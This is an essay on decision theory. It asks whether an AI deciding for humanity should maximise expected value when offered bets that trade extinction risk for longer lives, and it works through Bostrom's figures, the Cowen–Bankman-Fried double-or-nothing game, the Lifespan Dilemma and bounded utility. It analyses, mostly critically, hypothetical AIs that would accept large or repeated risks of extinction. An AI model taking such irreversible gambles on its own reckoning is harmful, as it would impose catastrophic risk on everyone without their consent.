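# Whether a powerful AI should maximise expected value when humanity is offered bets on its survival

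## The bet, and the terms needed to judge it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Its textbook examples mostly concern one person and a limited stake, such as whether to buy a lottery ticket or carry an umbrella. The same reasoning applies, at least in form, when everyone's survival is at stake. An artificial intelligence (AI) might have to choose, on behalf of all humanity, between leaving things as they are and accepting an *extinction bet*, in which humanity gains something, usually much longer lives, with probability *p* and goes extinct with probability 1 − *p*.

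The AI could use several rules for such choices, and they can give very different answers. It could weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the higher total, which is roughly what maximising expected value means. It could be risk-averse and require better odds than an expected-value maximiser would. Or it could start from the Kelly rule, which gamblers and investors use to decide what fraction of their money to stake. How much the answers differ depends on the bet, so it helps to consider specific bets.

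### Two bets

In the *doubling bet*, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the AI accepts, a win raises that average to 80 years and a loss kills everyone at once. The *long-life bet* has the same starting point and the same loss, but a win raises the average to 1,400 years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, used the figures of 40 and 1,400 years to ask when people should launch an AI far more capable than themselves. He got the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. This rough estimate is probably a little low, since people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood. The 1,400 rests on a guess that advanced AI could permanently hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries,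 about 0.07% a year. The average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

If humanity refuses either bet, it keeps the *status quo*, which is whatever it can expect without the bet, including ordinary deaths and background dangers. Everyone in these examples eventually dies, whichever option is chosen. The 40 years already account for deaths from disease, accidents and old age.

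### Expected value

An *outcome* is one way things could turn out, and its *value* is how good it is. If we measure value in life-years, the *expected value* of an option is the average of the life-years in its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the doubling bet this is *p* × 80 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or 80*p* years per person, and for the long-life bet it is 1,400*p*.

| Chance of surviving | Doubling bet (expected years) | Long-life bet (expected years) | Refusing |
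|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 28 | 40 |
| 10% | 8 | 140 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 700 | 40 |
| 90% | 72 | 1,260 | 40 |

The *break-even survival chance* is the lowest chance of survival at which an agent following a given rule would accept a given bet. For an AI that maximises expected life-years, it is 40/80, or 50%, in the doubling bet and 40/1,400, or about 2.9%, in the long-life bet. Bostrom stated the long-life threshold in terms of the risk of annihilation, which must be below 97% for launching to raise life expectancy.

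So an AI of this kind would accept the long-life bet at a 90% risk of killing everyone, and its arithmetic would be correct. Most people would find that alarming. Bostrom remarks that few people would take even the milder bet, a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and that they might still refuse if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life. For someone with 40 years left, the flip with the extra year is worth 40.5 expected years, so anyone who refuses it is not maximising expected life-years. They may be making a mistake, or the second 40 years may be worth less to them than the first.

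### Utility

Decision theorists allow for that possibility with *utility*, a number that represents how good an outcome is for the purpose of choosing under risk. *Expected utility* is the same sum as expected value, with utilities in place of life-years. Maximising either one leads to the same choice on every bet if utility is proportional to life-years, but can lead to very different choices if it isn't.

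Suppose, for illustration, that the utility of a life is the square root of the years left in it, with extinction at zero. Forty years then have a utility of about 6.3, 80 years about 8.9, and 1,400 years about 37.4. The break-even chance of survival is 6.3/8.9, or 71%, in the doubling bet and 6.3/37.4, or 17%, in the long-life bet. An AI with this utility function would still accept up to an 83% risk of extinction in the long-life bet, but it would require almost six times the chance of survival that it would if it simply maximised expected life-years.

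The word "utility" has two meanings. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that utility in decision theory is roughly a measure of how strongly an agent prefers things, while classical utilitarians and many moral philosophers use the word to mean welfare. A reader who confuses the two can easily mistake a theorem about rational preference for a proof of how much risk to take with human lives.

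### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

That theorem is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing among lotteries, that is, options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it starts from four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good.
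- *Transitivity*: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third possibility, at the same probability, into two options does not change which of them it prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if it can be represented as maximising the expectation of some utility function. The agent need not calculate this expectation.

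An AI that refused every bet with any chance of ending the species, however large the gain, would violate continuity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson consider the parallel case of a gamble with one's own life. Many people think no probability of death is small enough to accept in return for $10, yet presumably the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. The comparison applies only partly to extinction, since a pedestrian who dies leaves the rest of humanity alive. Still, an AI that refused to allow any increase in the risk of extinction could permit very little, because almost any large undertaking might raise that risk by a minute amount.

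Independence is more disputed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an asteroid will end humanity tomorrow whatever the AI decides. Independence implies that this shouldn't affect whether the AI prefers to accept or refuse a bet, since the risk is the same either way. This seems right, but the economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate Independence and don't think they have made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with small sums. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so no utility function for money can fit both preferences. Some philosophers conclude that people reason badly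 here, and others that Independence is too strict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as still the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends rationally, and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. The next question is what follows for the long-life bet if the AI satisfies all four conditions.

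The theorem does little to settle whether an AI should take the bet, because the utilities come from the AI's own preferences. To find the utility of 40 years, we set extinction at 0 and 1,400 years at 1, then find the survival chance at which the AI is indifferent between keeping the 40 years and taking the bet. That chance is the utility of 40 years on this scale. The theorem doesn't determine it, so one AI may be indifferent at 2.9% and another at 60%, and both can be coherent.

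The theorem does constrain an agent's choices across several bets. Suppose an AI breaks even at a 17% survival chance in the long-life bet and at 71% in the doubling bet. On the scale just described, 40 years have a utility of 0.17 and 80 years a utility of 0.17/0.71, or 0.24. If the AI later has 80 years and is offered a bet between 1,400 years and extinction, it must accept at any survival chance above 24%. Refusing at 30% would contradict its earlier preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions ensure this kind of consistency, but they don't make utility proportional to life-years or to the number of lives.

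The online essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues that anyone who consistently tries to steer the future in one direction must be an expected utility maximiser. Someone who accepts this can still turn down the long-life bet at even odds. Mogensen argues more generally that the theorem supports maximising expected moral value only if an impartial agent's utility increases linearly with moral value. On the standard reading, the theorem cannot establish this without assuming risk neutrality from the start. He adds that when a gamble can have infinitely many possible outcomes, the natural extensions of the theorem's conditions require utility to have an upper limit, but total welfare seems to have none. If that is right, a fully coherent agent cannot rank every gamble by its expected total welfare.

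Asking whether the AI should maximise expected utility means asking whether its preferences should be coherent in a particular way, whereas asking whether it should maximise expected value means asking how much risk of losing everyone it should accept for a given gain in years. An engineer who knew that an AI's preferences were perfectly coherent still could not predict whether it would take the long-life bet. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating expected utility theory with a non-linear utility function as an alternative to expected value theory.

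### Whose lives count

These sums count only people now alive, and whether anyone else should count is a separate dispute. Bostrom distinguishes a *person-affecting* view, which considers the interests of existing people, from an *impersonal* view, which also counts all the future generations that may or may not come to exist. (Person-affecting views usually also cover future people who will exist whatever anyone chooses.) He adopts the person-affecting view in his paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

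On the person-affecting view, extinction today would deprive some eight billion people of about 40 years of life each, or 320 billion life-years in total. That loss is vast but finite, and those people would have died eventually anyway. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes the lives of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

Counting future people can change the answer. Suppose that if humanity survives, whether because the AI refuses the bet or because it wins, future people will live a total of 10,000 years for each person alive today. The number is invented and could easily be far too low. Refusing then leads to 10,040 years per present person, and winning the long-life bet leads to 11,400. The break-even chance of winning, in expected life-years, rises from 2.9% to 88%. In the doubling bet, it rises from 50% to 99.6%. A larger future would bring both chances closer to 100%.

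Much depends on the assumption that the future is equally large whether humanity wins the bet or refuses it. If winning also multiplied the size of the future by 35, the break-even chance would fall back to 2.9%. If humanity is likely to go extinct soon without the bet, there is less of a future to protect by refusing. The impersonal view favours caution on many assumptions, but not on all of them, because it gives more weight to anything that changes the long run, for better or worse.

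Life-years also may not capture what extinction would destroy. Mogensen notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and early, and that the main difference seems to be that others will survive them. Some philosophers think this difference matters because of the number of good lives still to come. Others think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. Fanciullo describes one such view, on which humanity has this kind of value, as art and cultures do, in addition to the value of the good lives its members will lead. Someone who holds this view could care a great deal about extinction while giving no weight to the number of future people.

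Some philosophers also expect future lives to contain too much suffering, which might make the impersonal sum negative. A related idea, the *procreation asymmetry*, is that creating a miserable life makes the world worse while creating a happy one does not make it better. Critics have argued that anyone who believes this should welcome extinction, since among billions of future people a few would surely be miserable and the happiness of the rest would not offset their misery. Mogensen replies that this argument needs the premise that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad overall, which defenders of the asymmetry have independent reasons to reject. But if adding happy lives can cancel out bad things without being good, it can also cancel out good things, which makes it hard to show that survival is better than extinction.

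### How these bets differ from a casino's

A gambler who makes many small roulette bets will usually end up near the expected result, but an extinction bet has a single outcome for everyone. At a 10% chance of survival, the long-life bet has an expected value of 140 years per person, but either everyone dies or everyone can expect another 1,400 years. If eight billion people each took the same gamble separately, like patients deciding on a risky operation, about 800 million would survive and could expect another 1,400 years each. The average across all eight billion would be close to 140, and the human species would survive. Expected life-years for existing people are the same in both cases, so an AI that maximised them would be indifferent between the two.

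The gambler can also bet only part of their money, but an AI that takes an extinction bet stakes everyone. A loss would be permanent. People recover from bankruptcy, and countries have recovered from wars and plagues, but after extinction nobody would be left to rebuild or to learn that the odds were wrong.

Unlike a gambler who stakes their own money, the AI would be making a bet whose result falls on eight billion people, and it might well outlast them. Those people include newborns with most of a lifetime ahead and patients with weeks to live, who would probably not agree on what odds to accept.

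## Maximising expected value when the bet is repeated

The doubling bet breaks even at a 50% chance of survival, so an AI that maximises expected life-years accepts it at 51%, even though this only raises the expected years per person from 40 to 40.8. Suppose that after every win, humanity is offered another doubling of its remaining years on the same terms. The AI's reason for accepting the first offer applies equally to all the later ones, and humanity is unlikely to survive more than a few of them.

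### A second Earth or nothing

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game of this kind. Bankman-Fried then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give most of his fortune away. He described himself as a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, and felt strongly that a Benthamite should be *risk-neutral* about social welfare, which means ranking bets by expected value alone. Cowen then offered him a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

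Bankman-Fried accepted the bet on the assumption that the two Earths would be in universes that could not interact. Otherwise, humanity might eventually have settled the second planet anyway, and the copy would not double the value. Cowen told him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried then questioned how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, but answered the hypothetical anyway. When Cowen objected that repeating the bet would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it would not necessarily do so and might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

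Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, later reprinted the exchange beside a remark by Judge Kaplan, who presided over Bankman-Fried's fraud trial. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried was willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth. The fraud is a good reason to distrust Bankman-Fried with other people's money, but it doesn't weaken his argument about the game.

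### What repetition does to the numbers

Let one Earth have a value of 1. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, and the chance that anyone is still alive by 0.51. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ and the chance of survival is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance of survival | Earths if humanity survives | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
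| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | about 34 billion | 2.00 |

Ten rounds raise the expected value by 22% and leave a 1 in 840 chance that anyone survives. The online essay *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* compares taking these ten rounds with keeping one Earth as it is today. Its author strongly prefers keeping the one Earth, but thinks Bankman-Fried sincerely preferred the gamble and was not mistaken about the facts.

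No number of rounds maximises expected value, because playing one more would always add another 2%. An AI that decides round by round therefore never stops, and humanity goes extinct with probability 1, on average after about two rounds. Playing for ever has an expected value of zero, which is worse than refusing at the start, even though each extra round looked like an improvement.

Only a player who stops at some point can reach the enormously valuable existence that Bankman-Fried hoped for. According to the essay, he assumed a finite number of rounds, but he does not state that condition in the transcript, and it would only partly help him. A player who maximises expected value should play every round if Cowen fixes the number in advance. If the player chooses the number, expected value gives no reason to stop at any particular round.

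After ten rounds, all of the expected value comes from the one history in which humanity wins every round. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin objects to letting such unlikely histories decide what to do. She attributed the high expected value of staking everything to scenarios with zero probability, which was slightly wrong because, as a reader pointed out, scenarios whose total probability is zero add nothing to an expected value. After any finite number of rounds, the winning streak has a tiny positive probability, and its prize is large enough to make up for that.

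Her main objection still holds after the correction. Accepting one gamble with a low chance of success is ordinary risk-taking, and she thinks people should do more of it. Bankman-Fried gave FTX a 20% chance of succeeding when he founded it, and he could have justified that decision without being risk-neutral, since there was a great deal to gain and little to lose. A policy of accepting gambles with *arbitrarily* low chances of success, as long as the prizes grow fast enough, is much stranger.

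Cowen's objection alludes to the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a version in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite, yet the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. Gabriel Cramér in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 answered that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. This solves the puzzle for money, but the puzzle returns if the prizes are amounts of utility, unless utility has an upper limit. Cowen's game is harsher in that the player risks all previous winnings in every round, while a St Petersburg player always wins something.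 It also causes trouble without infinite sums, because any fixed number of rounds has a finite expected value.

### Bets that pay in utility

The prize in Cowen's game is more Earths, so a player could refuse to play because a second Earth matters less to them than the first. A thought experiment from an online discussion of extinction risk removes that reason by making the prize utility. The player draws cards from an infinite deck. Half the cards have a star, and each star drawn doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life. One card in ten has a skull, and drawing one kills the player. The remaining 40% do nothing.

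If death has a utility of zero, each card multiplies expected utility by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.4, far above Cowen's 1.02. Each card reduces the chance of survival by only a tenth. After ten cards, the player's expected utility has risen about 29-fold, and they have a 35% chance of being alive. After 100 cards, that chance is about 1 in 38,000.

Someone who refused Cowen's game might well draw a card or two here. An agent that maximises expected utility would have to keep drawing unless its utility had a ceiling, in which case nobody could offer to double it beyond some point. It can't object that twice the utility is less than twice as good, because utility is by definition the quantity whose expectation it maximises. A player whose utility has no ceiling and who wants to stop after five cards is therefore rejecting expected utility maximisation itself, not just the idea that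 lives or years add up.

The same discussion grew out of a claim about much smaller stakes, that for a rational agent a 1% gain in utility balances a 1% risk of destroying everything. The exact break-even risk is about 0.99%, because a 99.01% chance of 1.01 is worth about 1. Most people would say they'd never accept such a trade. Defenders of the claim reply that these people misunderstand the offer because they imagine 1% more comfort or pleasure. They correctly feel that extra comfort has diminishing returns, but utility already accounts for those, along with whatever the agent cares about in other people's lives.

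The reply is sound, but it makes the claim less alarming than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that adding the same number to all of an agent's utilities changes none of its choices. Phrases such as "double the utility" and "1% more utility" therefore mean nothing until someone decides where zero lies. The claim puts zero at destruction, so a 1% gain is one hundredth of the difference in utility between the status quo and extinction. That would be about five extra months of life for every living person if the AI's utility is the number of life-years, or nearly ten months if it is the square root of that number. An agent that thought extinction far worse than any loss of years might never meet an offer worth 1%. The arithmetic shows that a coherent agent would risk extinction for a large enough gain, if one existed, but not that a minor convenience is ever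 large enough.

### Testing the case for playing

Anyone who accepts Cowen's game for Bankman-Fried's reasons has to believe that lives count equally, that a second Earth is worth as much as the first, and that the value of an outcome should be weighted in proportion to its probability. None of these beliefs is absurd, but each is a bigger assumption than it seems.

Most people agree that lives count equally when a rescuer has to choose whom to save. Playing the game also requires believing that a new life makes up for a lost one. Bankman-Fried seems to have held this belief. Earlier in the interview, Cowen suggested that a utilitarian should not spend much on extending lives when society could cheaply encourage people to have more children, and Bankman-Fried said that this was why life-extension research did not much appeal to him.

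In Cowen's game, existing people face a 49% chance of death and, on a person-affecting view, gain nothing from the second Earth if they win, so the break-even survival chance on that view is 100%. In the doubling bet, the people who bear the risk also receive the extra years. An AI that maximised expected life-years for existing people would therefore accept the doubling bet at 51% and refuse Cowen's game at the same odds, even though its attitude to risk is the same in both cases.

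A risk-neutral player should refuse the opening round if a second Earth would add less than about 96% of the value of the first. If the first Earth is worth 1 and the second adds *v*, the round breaks even when 0.51 × (1 + *v*) = 1, which makes *v* about 0.96. Someone who values humanity partly as people value a culture or a work of art might easily put *v* lower, since duplicating a painting does not double its value.

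*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* doubts that two Earths are twice as valuable as one, but Cowen could answer by improving the terms. The paper therefore considers a version in which each round has an even chance of multiplying the number of Earths by a million. Anyone who refuses this bet for the same reason must think a million Earths are less than twice as good as one. The paper still rejects the bet, because almost everyone on Earth would object to it. In the last version, 60% of voters worldwide have approved the bet, and an official can only veto it or let it go ahead. The paper has no further objections and is unsure what the official should do.

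The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that a good decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have, not only the best, the worst or the most likely, and should weight each in proportion to its probability. But like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this argument supports maximising expected *utility*, and Bankman-Fried's view also requires utility to be proportional to the number of Earths.

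Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, separates the two ideas with an example. A disease has infected 1,000 people, and an official must choose between a response that is certain to save 400 of them and one that has a 50% chance of saving all of them and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The risky response saves 500 people on average, but many of us would choose the safe one, and Zhao sees nothing obviously objectionable in that. People who choose it may value the thousandth life as much as the first and still want to be sure of saving someone.

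In some cases, risk neutrality is clearly reasonable. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* describes a town whose 1,024 residents all have a fatal parasite. A benefactor has one gold coin, enough to cure one resident chosen at random. A pharmacist offers a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the benefactor's money and a 49% chance of losing it all, which the benefactor can repeat as many times as they like. If the benefactor keeps the coin, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of living. Betting ten times in a row raises that to 1 in 840, because ten wins would pay to cure everyone.

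The odds are the same as in Cowen's game, but here every resident's prospects improve. Ten rounds of Cowen's game expose each living person to a danger they would not otherwise have faced, with a 1 in 840 chance of surviving it. This difference is a reason to look at each person's prospects as well as the total, an idea that the economist John Harsanyi built into a theorem about social choice. But if the benefactor keeps betting instead of keeping the coin, the townspeople lose the certainty that one of them will live, and the whole town will almost certainly die.

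### Why long-run averages do not help

A common defence of maximising expected value is that if someone takes the same gamble many times and the results are independent, the average result will tend towards the expected value. The essay *On expected utility, part 1: Skyscrapers and madmen* considers a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Over a vast number of such choices, always gambling would almost certainly save about ten times as many people.

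According to the essay, this is not enough to justify the gamble in general, because someone may face the choice only once and so have no long run to appeal to. The results may also be linked, so that if the gamble fails once, it fails every time. In a comment on the essay, a reader added that the argument favours maximising the expected amount of a good only if later opportunities do not depend on earlier results.

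Extinction bets violate that condition, because a single loss ends the series. To see where the average in Cowen's game comes from, imagine a million separate Earths that each play ten rounds. About 1,190 of them win every round and become 1,024 Earths each, which makes about 1.22 million in total. Across a million independent games, the actual gain would be very close to the expected 22%.

A single Earth that plays many rounds in sequence does not receive this average, because the results of the rounds multiply and one zero makes the whole product zero. Under the Kelly rule, which is based on this multiplication, a bettor holds back part of the stake. The expected value of 1.22 Earths after ten rounds is nearly useless as a guide to one planet's prospects, because in 839 cases out of 840 nothing is left.

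### The best defence of risk neutrality for altruists

Bankman-Fried argued that people who want to help others should be risk-neutral, even if selfish people should not. Constantin quotes the argument from an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. A rich person soon runs out of things to buy for themselves, but he thought the world's problems were so large that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. He also thought that doing more good never becomes less worthwhile. On this argument, a donor should be indifferent between $1 billion for certain and a coin flip for $2 billion or nothing.

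Constantin replies that donors fund the best projects first, so the second billion does less good than the first. This is a strong argument about bets for money, but it doesn't apply to bets whose prize is the good itself, such as lives saved or whole Earths. Even for those bets, Bankman-Fried's conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can value every life equally and still dislike the risk of saving nobody, as in the disease example.

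Zhao offers altruists a better argument. He accepts that someone may reasonably prefer the safe response when there is only one outbreak, then asks which policy they would prefer if disease agencies faced choices like this hundreds of times. Over 100 independent outbreaks, the risky response saves 50,000 people on average and the safe one saves exactly 40,000. The risky response has only about a 3% chance of saving no more people than the safe one.

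The risky policy's average advantage grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the typical spread of the total grows only with the square root of that number. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved would therefore choose the safe response to one outbreak, which has an expected utility of 20 against 15.8 for the risky one. Over 100 outbreaks, they would choose the risky policy, which has an expected utility of about 223 against 200 for the safe one.

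Zhao draws on theorems showing a similar result for every agent that is not extraordinarily risk-averse. All these agents should prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the higher expected value, provided the series of bets is long enough and meets some other conditions. One exception is an agent that would rather lose $50 for certain than face a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

Zhao then argues that we should judge each choice by the policy it belongs to. A person deciding for a lifetime should choose the best overall plan and keep to it, even when a single choice on its own seems to favour caution. People deciding together should follow the rule they would all prefer everyone to follow. He concedes that this gives a weaker reason to someone with only a few decisions left.

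The argument is persuasive for hospitals, charities and most of what governments do. Zhao's conditions make it hard to extend to extinction bets. The gambles must be independent, and no single decision may outweigh the rest. He gives a decision about a million lives as an example of one that would outweigh the rest for an ordinary person. An extinction bet puts eight billion lives at risk, along with any future generations. Zhao also leaves aside acts that violate moral constraints, including constraints on actively exposing people to a risk of harm, and an AI that accepts an extinction bet exposes everyone to a risk of death.

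If we judge whole policies, as Zhao recommends, repetition makes the risky disease policy more attractive to a moderately risk-averse agent but gives that agent a reason to refuse Cowen's game. Suppose utility is the square root of the number of Earths. Each round of the game then multiplies expected utility by 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, so after ten rounds it is less than 4% of its starting value.

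In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) defends risk neutrality in moral decisions differently, arguing that it follows from evidential decision theory given plausible assumptions about the world. On this theory, an agent weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, even if the act would not cause the outcome. Causal decision theorists count only what an act would cause, so they can agree that evidential decision theory leads to risk neutrality under those assumptions and still reject risk neutrality.

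Risk neutrality has another problem, whatever the odds. We can calculate expected value in Cowen's game because he fixes the value of each Earth, but nobody can fix the value of humanity's actual future. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that, on the evidence we have, the future's expected value is plausibly undefined, meaning that no single number could correctly represent it. If so, an impartial AI that added up all value and ranked its options by expected value alone would have no basis for preferring any real option to another, so it would have no basis for refusing an extinction bet rather than accepting it.

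## Long chains of small risks, and whether the value of survival has a ceiling

Each round of Cowen's game carries a 49% risk of losing everything, so a cautious player has good reason to refuse the first round. An offer that lowers the chance of survival by one part in a million is much harder to turn down, especially if the prize is enormous. Yet an AI that accepts enough of these offers leaves humanity with almost no chance of surviving.

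### The Lifespan Dilemma

In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) built a chain of such offers from an argument by Wei Dai. The player starts with a 20% chance of dying within the hour and an 80% chance of living for a number of years written as a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. For a penny, a trader will raise that number of years to a 1 followed by as many zeros as there were years in the old lifespan, but will also multiply the chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it from 80% to 79.99992%. The trader then keeps repeating the offer, free of charge.

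After *n* acceptances, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ.

| Offers accepted | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.99992% |
| 1,000 | 79.92% |
| 693,147 | 40% |
| 1 million | 29% |
| 10 million | 1 in 27,500 |
| 2.3 billion | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The chance reaches 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ when *n* is (ln 0.8 + 1,000 × ln 10) ÷ (−ln 0.999999), or about 2,302,360,798. Yudkowsky writes the final lifespan as a tower of 2,302,360,800 tens, each the exponent of the one below. The first lifespan is a tower of three tens and each acceptance adds one more ten, so his figure is right to within a layer or so.

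The trader then offers to restore the original 80% gamble for another penny. A player who agrees has paid two cents to end up with the gamble they started with. They preferred each gamble to the one before it, but the first to the last. Dai had argued that anyone whose utility rises without limit as life gets longer must be willing to swap the 80% chance for a minuscule chance of a sufficiently longer life. Yudkowsky saw that the swap could be split into steps that each look worth taking, so someone who accepts the steps but rejects the result contradicts themselves. He admitted that the puzzle confused him.

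In Cowen's game, chance decides each round before the next begins. Here no gamble is played until the trading stops, so the player can compare the first gamble with the last before accepting any. But they still have no more reason to stop at one offer than at the next.

The player still accepts every offer if utility is the logarithm of lifespan, even though extra years then matter less and less. On this scale, living ten times as long always adds the same amount of utility. The starting lifespan has a utility of ten billion, and the lifespan in the first offer has a utility of 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The logarithm removes one layer from the tower of exponents, but each offer adds a layer, so the gain in utility still outweighs the added risk.

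If utility grows more slowly still, and equals the number of tens in the tower, expected utility after *n* acceptances is 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ × (*n* + 3). This peaks after about a million acceptances, so the player stops there, with a 29% chance of survival. But Yudkowsky's trader also offers better prizes, including a tower whose height is itself given by a tower, for a cut in the chance of survival of only one part in ten billion. As long as utility has no ceiling, the trader can find prizes that grow fast enough to keep the player accepting. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a wiki entry on the puzzle by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, concludes that the way out seems to require either a ceiling on utility or giving up expected utility maximisation.

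The same chain of offers can be applied to a species. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the day, and an AI can lengthen humanity's future on the trader's terms. Accepting the first offer causes 6,400 deaths in expectation, out of eight billion people. If the AI accepts one offer a second, humanity's chance of survival will have halved after eight days and fallen to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ after 73 years.

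On an impersonal view, it is harder to find a point at which more time stops being worth having for a species than for one person. A single mind might not be able to make good use of so many years, but new people could live in the years a species gains.

### Three ways out

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that the problem does not depend on expected utility theory. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

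Behind the story are three claims that cannot all be true:

- *Worthwhile trades*: some reduction in probability is so slight that a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for it.
- *A limit on long shots*: some sure payoff is good enough, and some probability small enough, that no prize at that probability is worth giving up the sure payoff.
- *Transitivity*: "better than" carries over from one step to the next, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires.

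If we can always improve on a gamble by accepting a slightly lower probability of a much larger payoff, we can start with any sure payoff and keep trading until the probability is as small as we like. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, however unlikely it is to pay off.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who gives up worthwhile trades *timid* and someone who gives up the limit on long shots *reckless*. Anyone who wants to avoid both must give up transitivity. Yudkowsky's two-cent loss illustrates one problem with doing so. An AI with intransitive preferences might pay to make a series of trades that returns it to where it started, and describing the series to it clearly would not be enough to make its preferences consistent. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option to other philosophers, but they think it reasonable to take it more seriously given the problems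 with the other two.

A generalised St Petersburg gamble creates a problem for a reckless agent. For such an agent, there is a sequence of prizes in which a half chance of the first is better than some sure payoff, a quarter chance of the second is better than the first for certain, an eighth chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single game that awards each prize with its stated probability is then better than any of the prizes. So whichever future a reckless AI won for humanity by playing, it would prefer to give up that future and play again.

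The problem is worse when payoffs can be infinite. For any sure finite payoff, a reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite one. An infinite payoff is better still, so the agent must also prefer a tiny chance of that. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain, correctly, that nothing can produce infinite value. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything on the search and continue until they are completely certain it will fail.

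Real choices might be less strange. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping our descendants survive and flourish might be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. An AI that believed this would have a strong reason to protect humanity. But that reason depends on the AI's beliefs about the world, and an extinction bet with a large enough prize could outweigh it.

### A ceiling on utility

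An agent that maximises expected utility is timid, in this sense, exactly when its utility has a ceiling. A simple example is *u*(*L*) = 1 − exp(−*L*/1,000), where *L* is the number of years each person will live and extinction has a utility of 0. Utility rises with every extra year but never reaches 1. So if humanity is sure of *L* years, the AI will never accept a risk of extinction greater than exp(−*L*/1,000), however large the prize.

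| Years each person is sure of | Utility | Largest risk any extension can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.039 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 1,400 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.0045% |
| 20,000 | almost 1 | 1 in 485 million |

This AI would turn down Yudkowsky's first offer. It stops accepting one-in-a-million cuts to the chance of survival once everyone is sure of living about 13,800 years. If everyone started with a sure 40 years and each offer multiplied lifespans by ten, the AI would accept three offers and refuse the fourth. Those three would raise lifespans to 40,000 years and lower the chance of survival by a total of three in a million.

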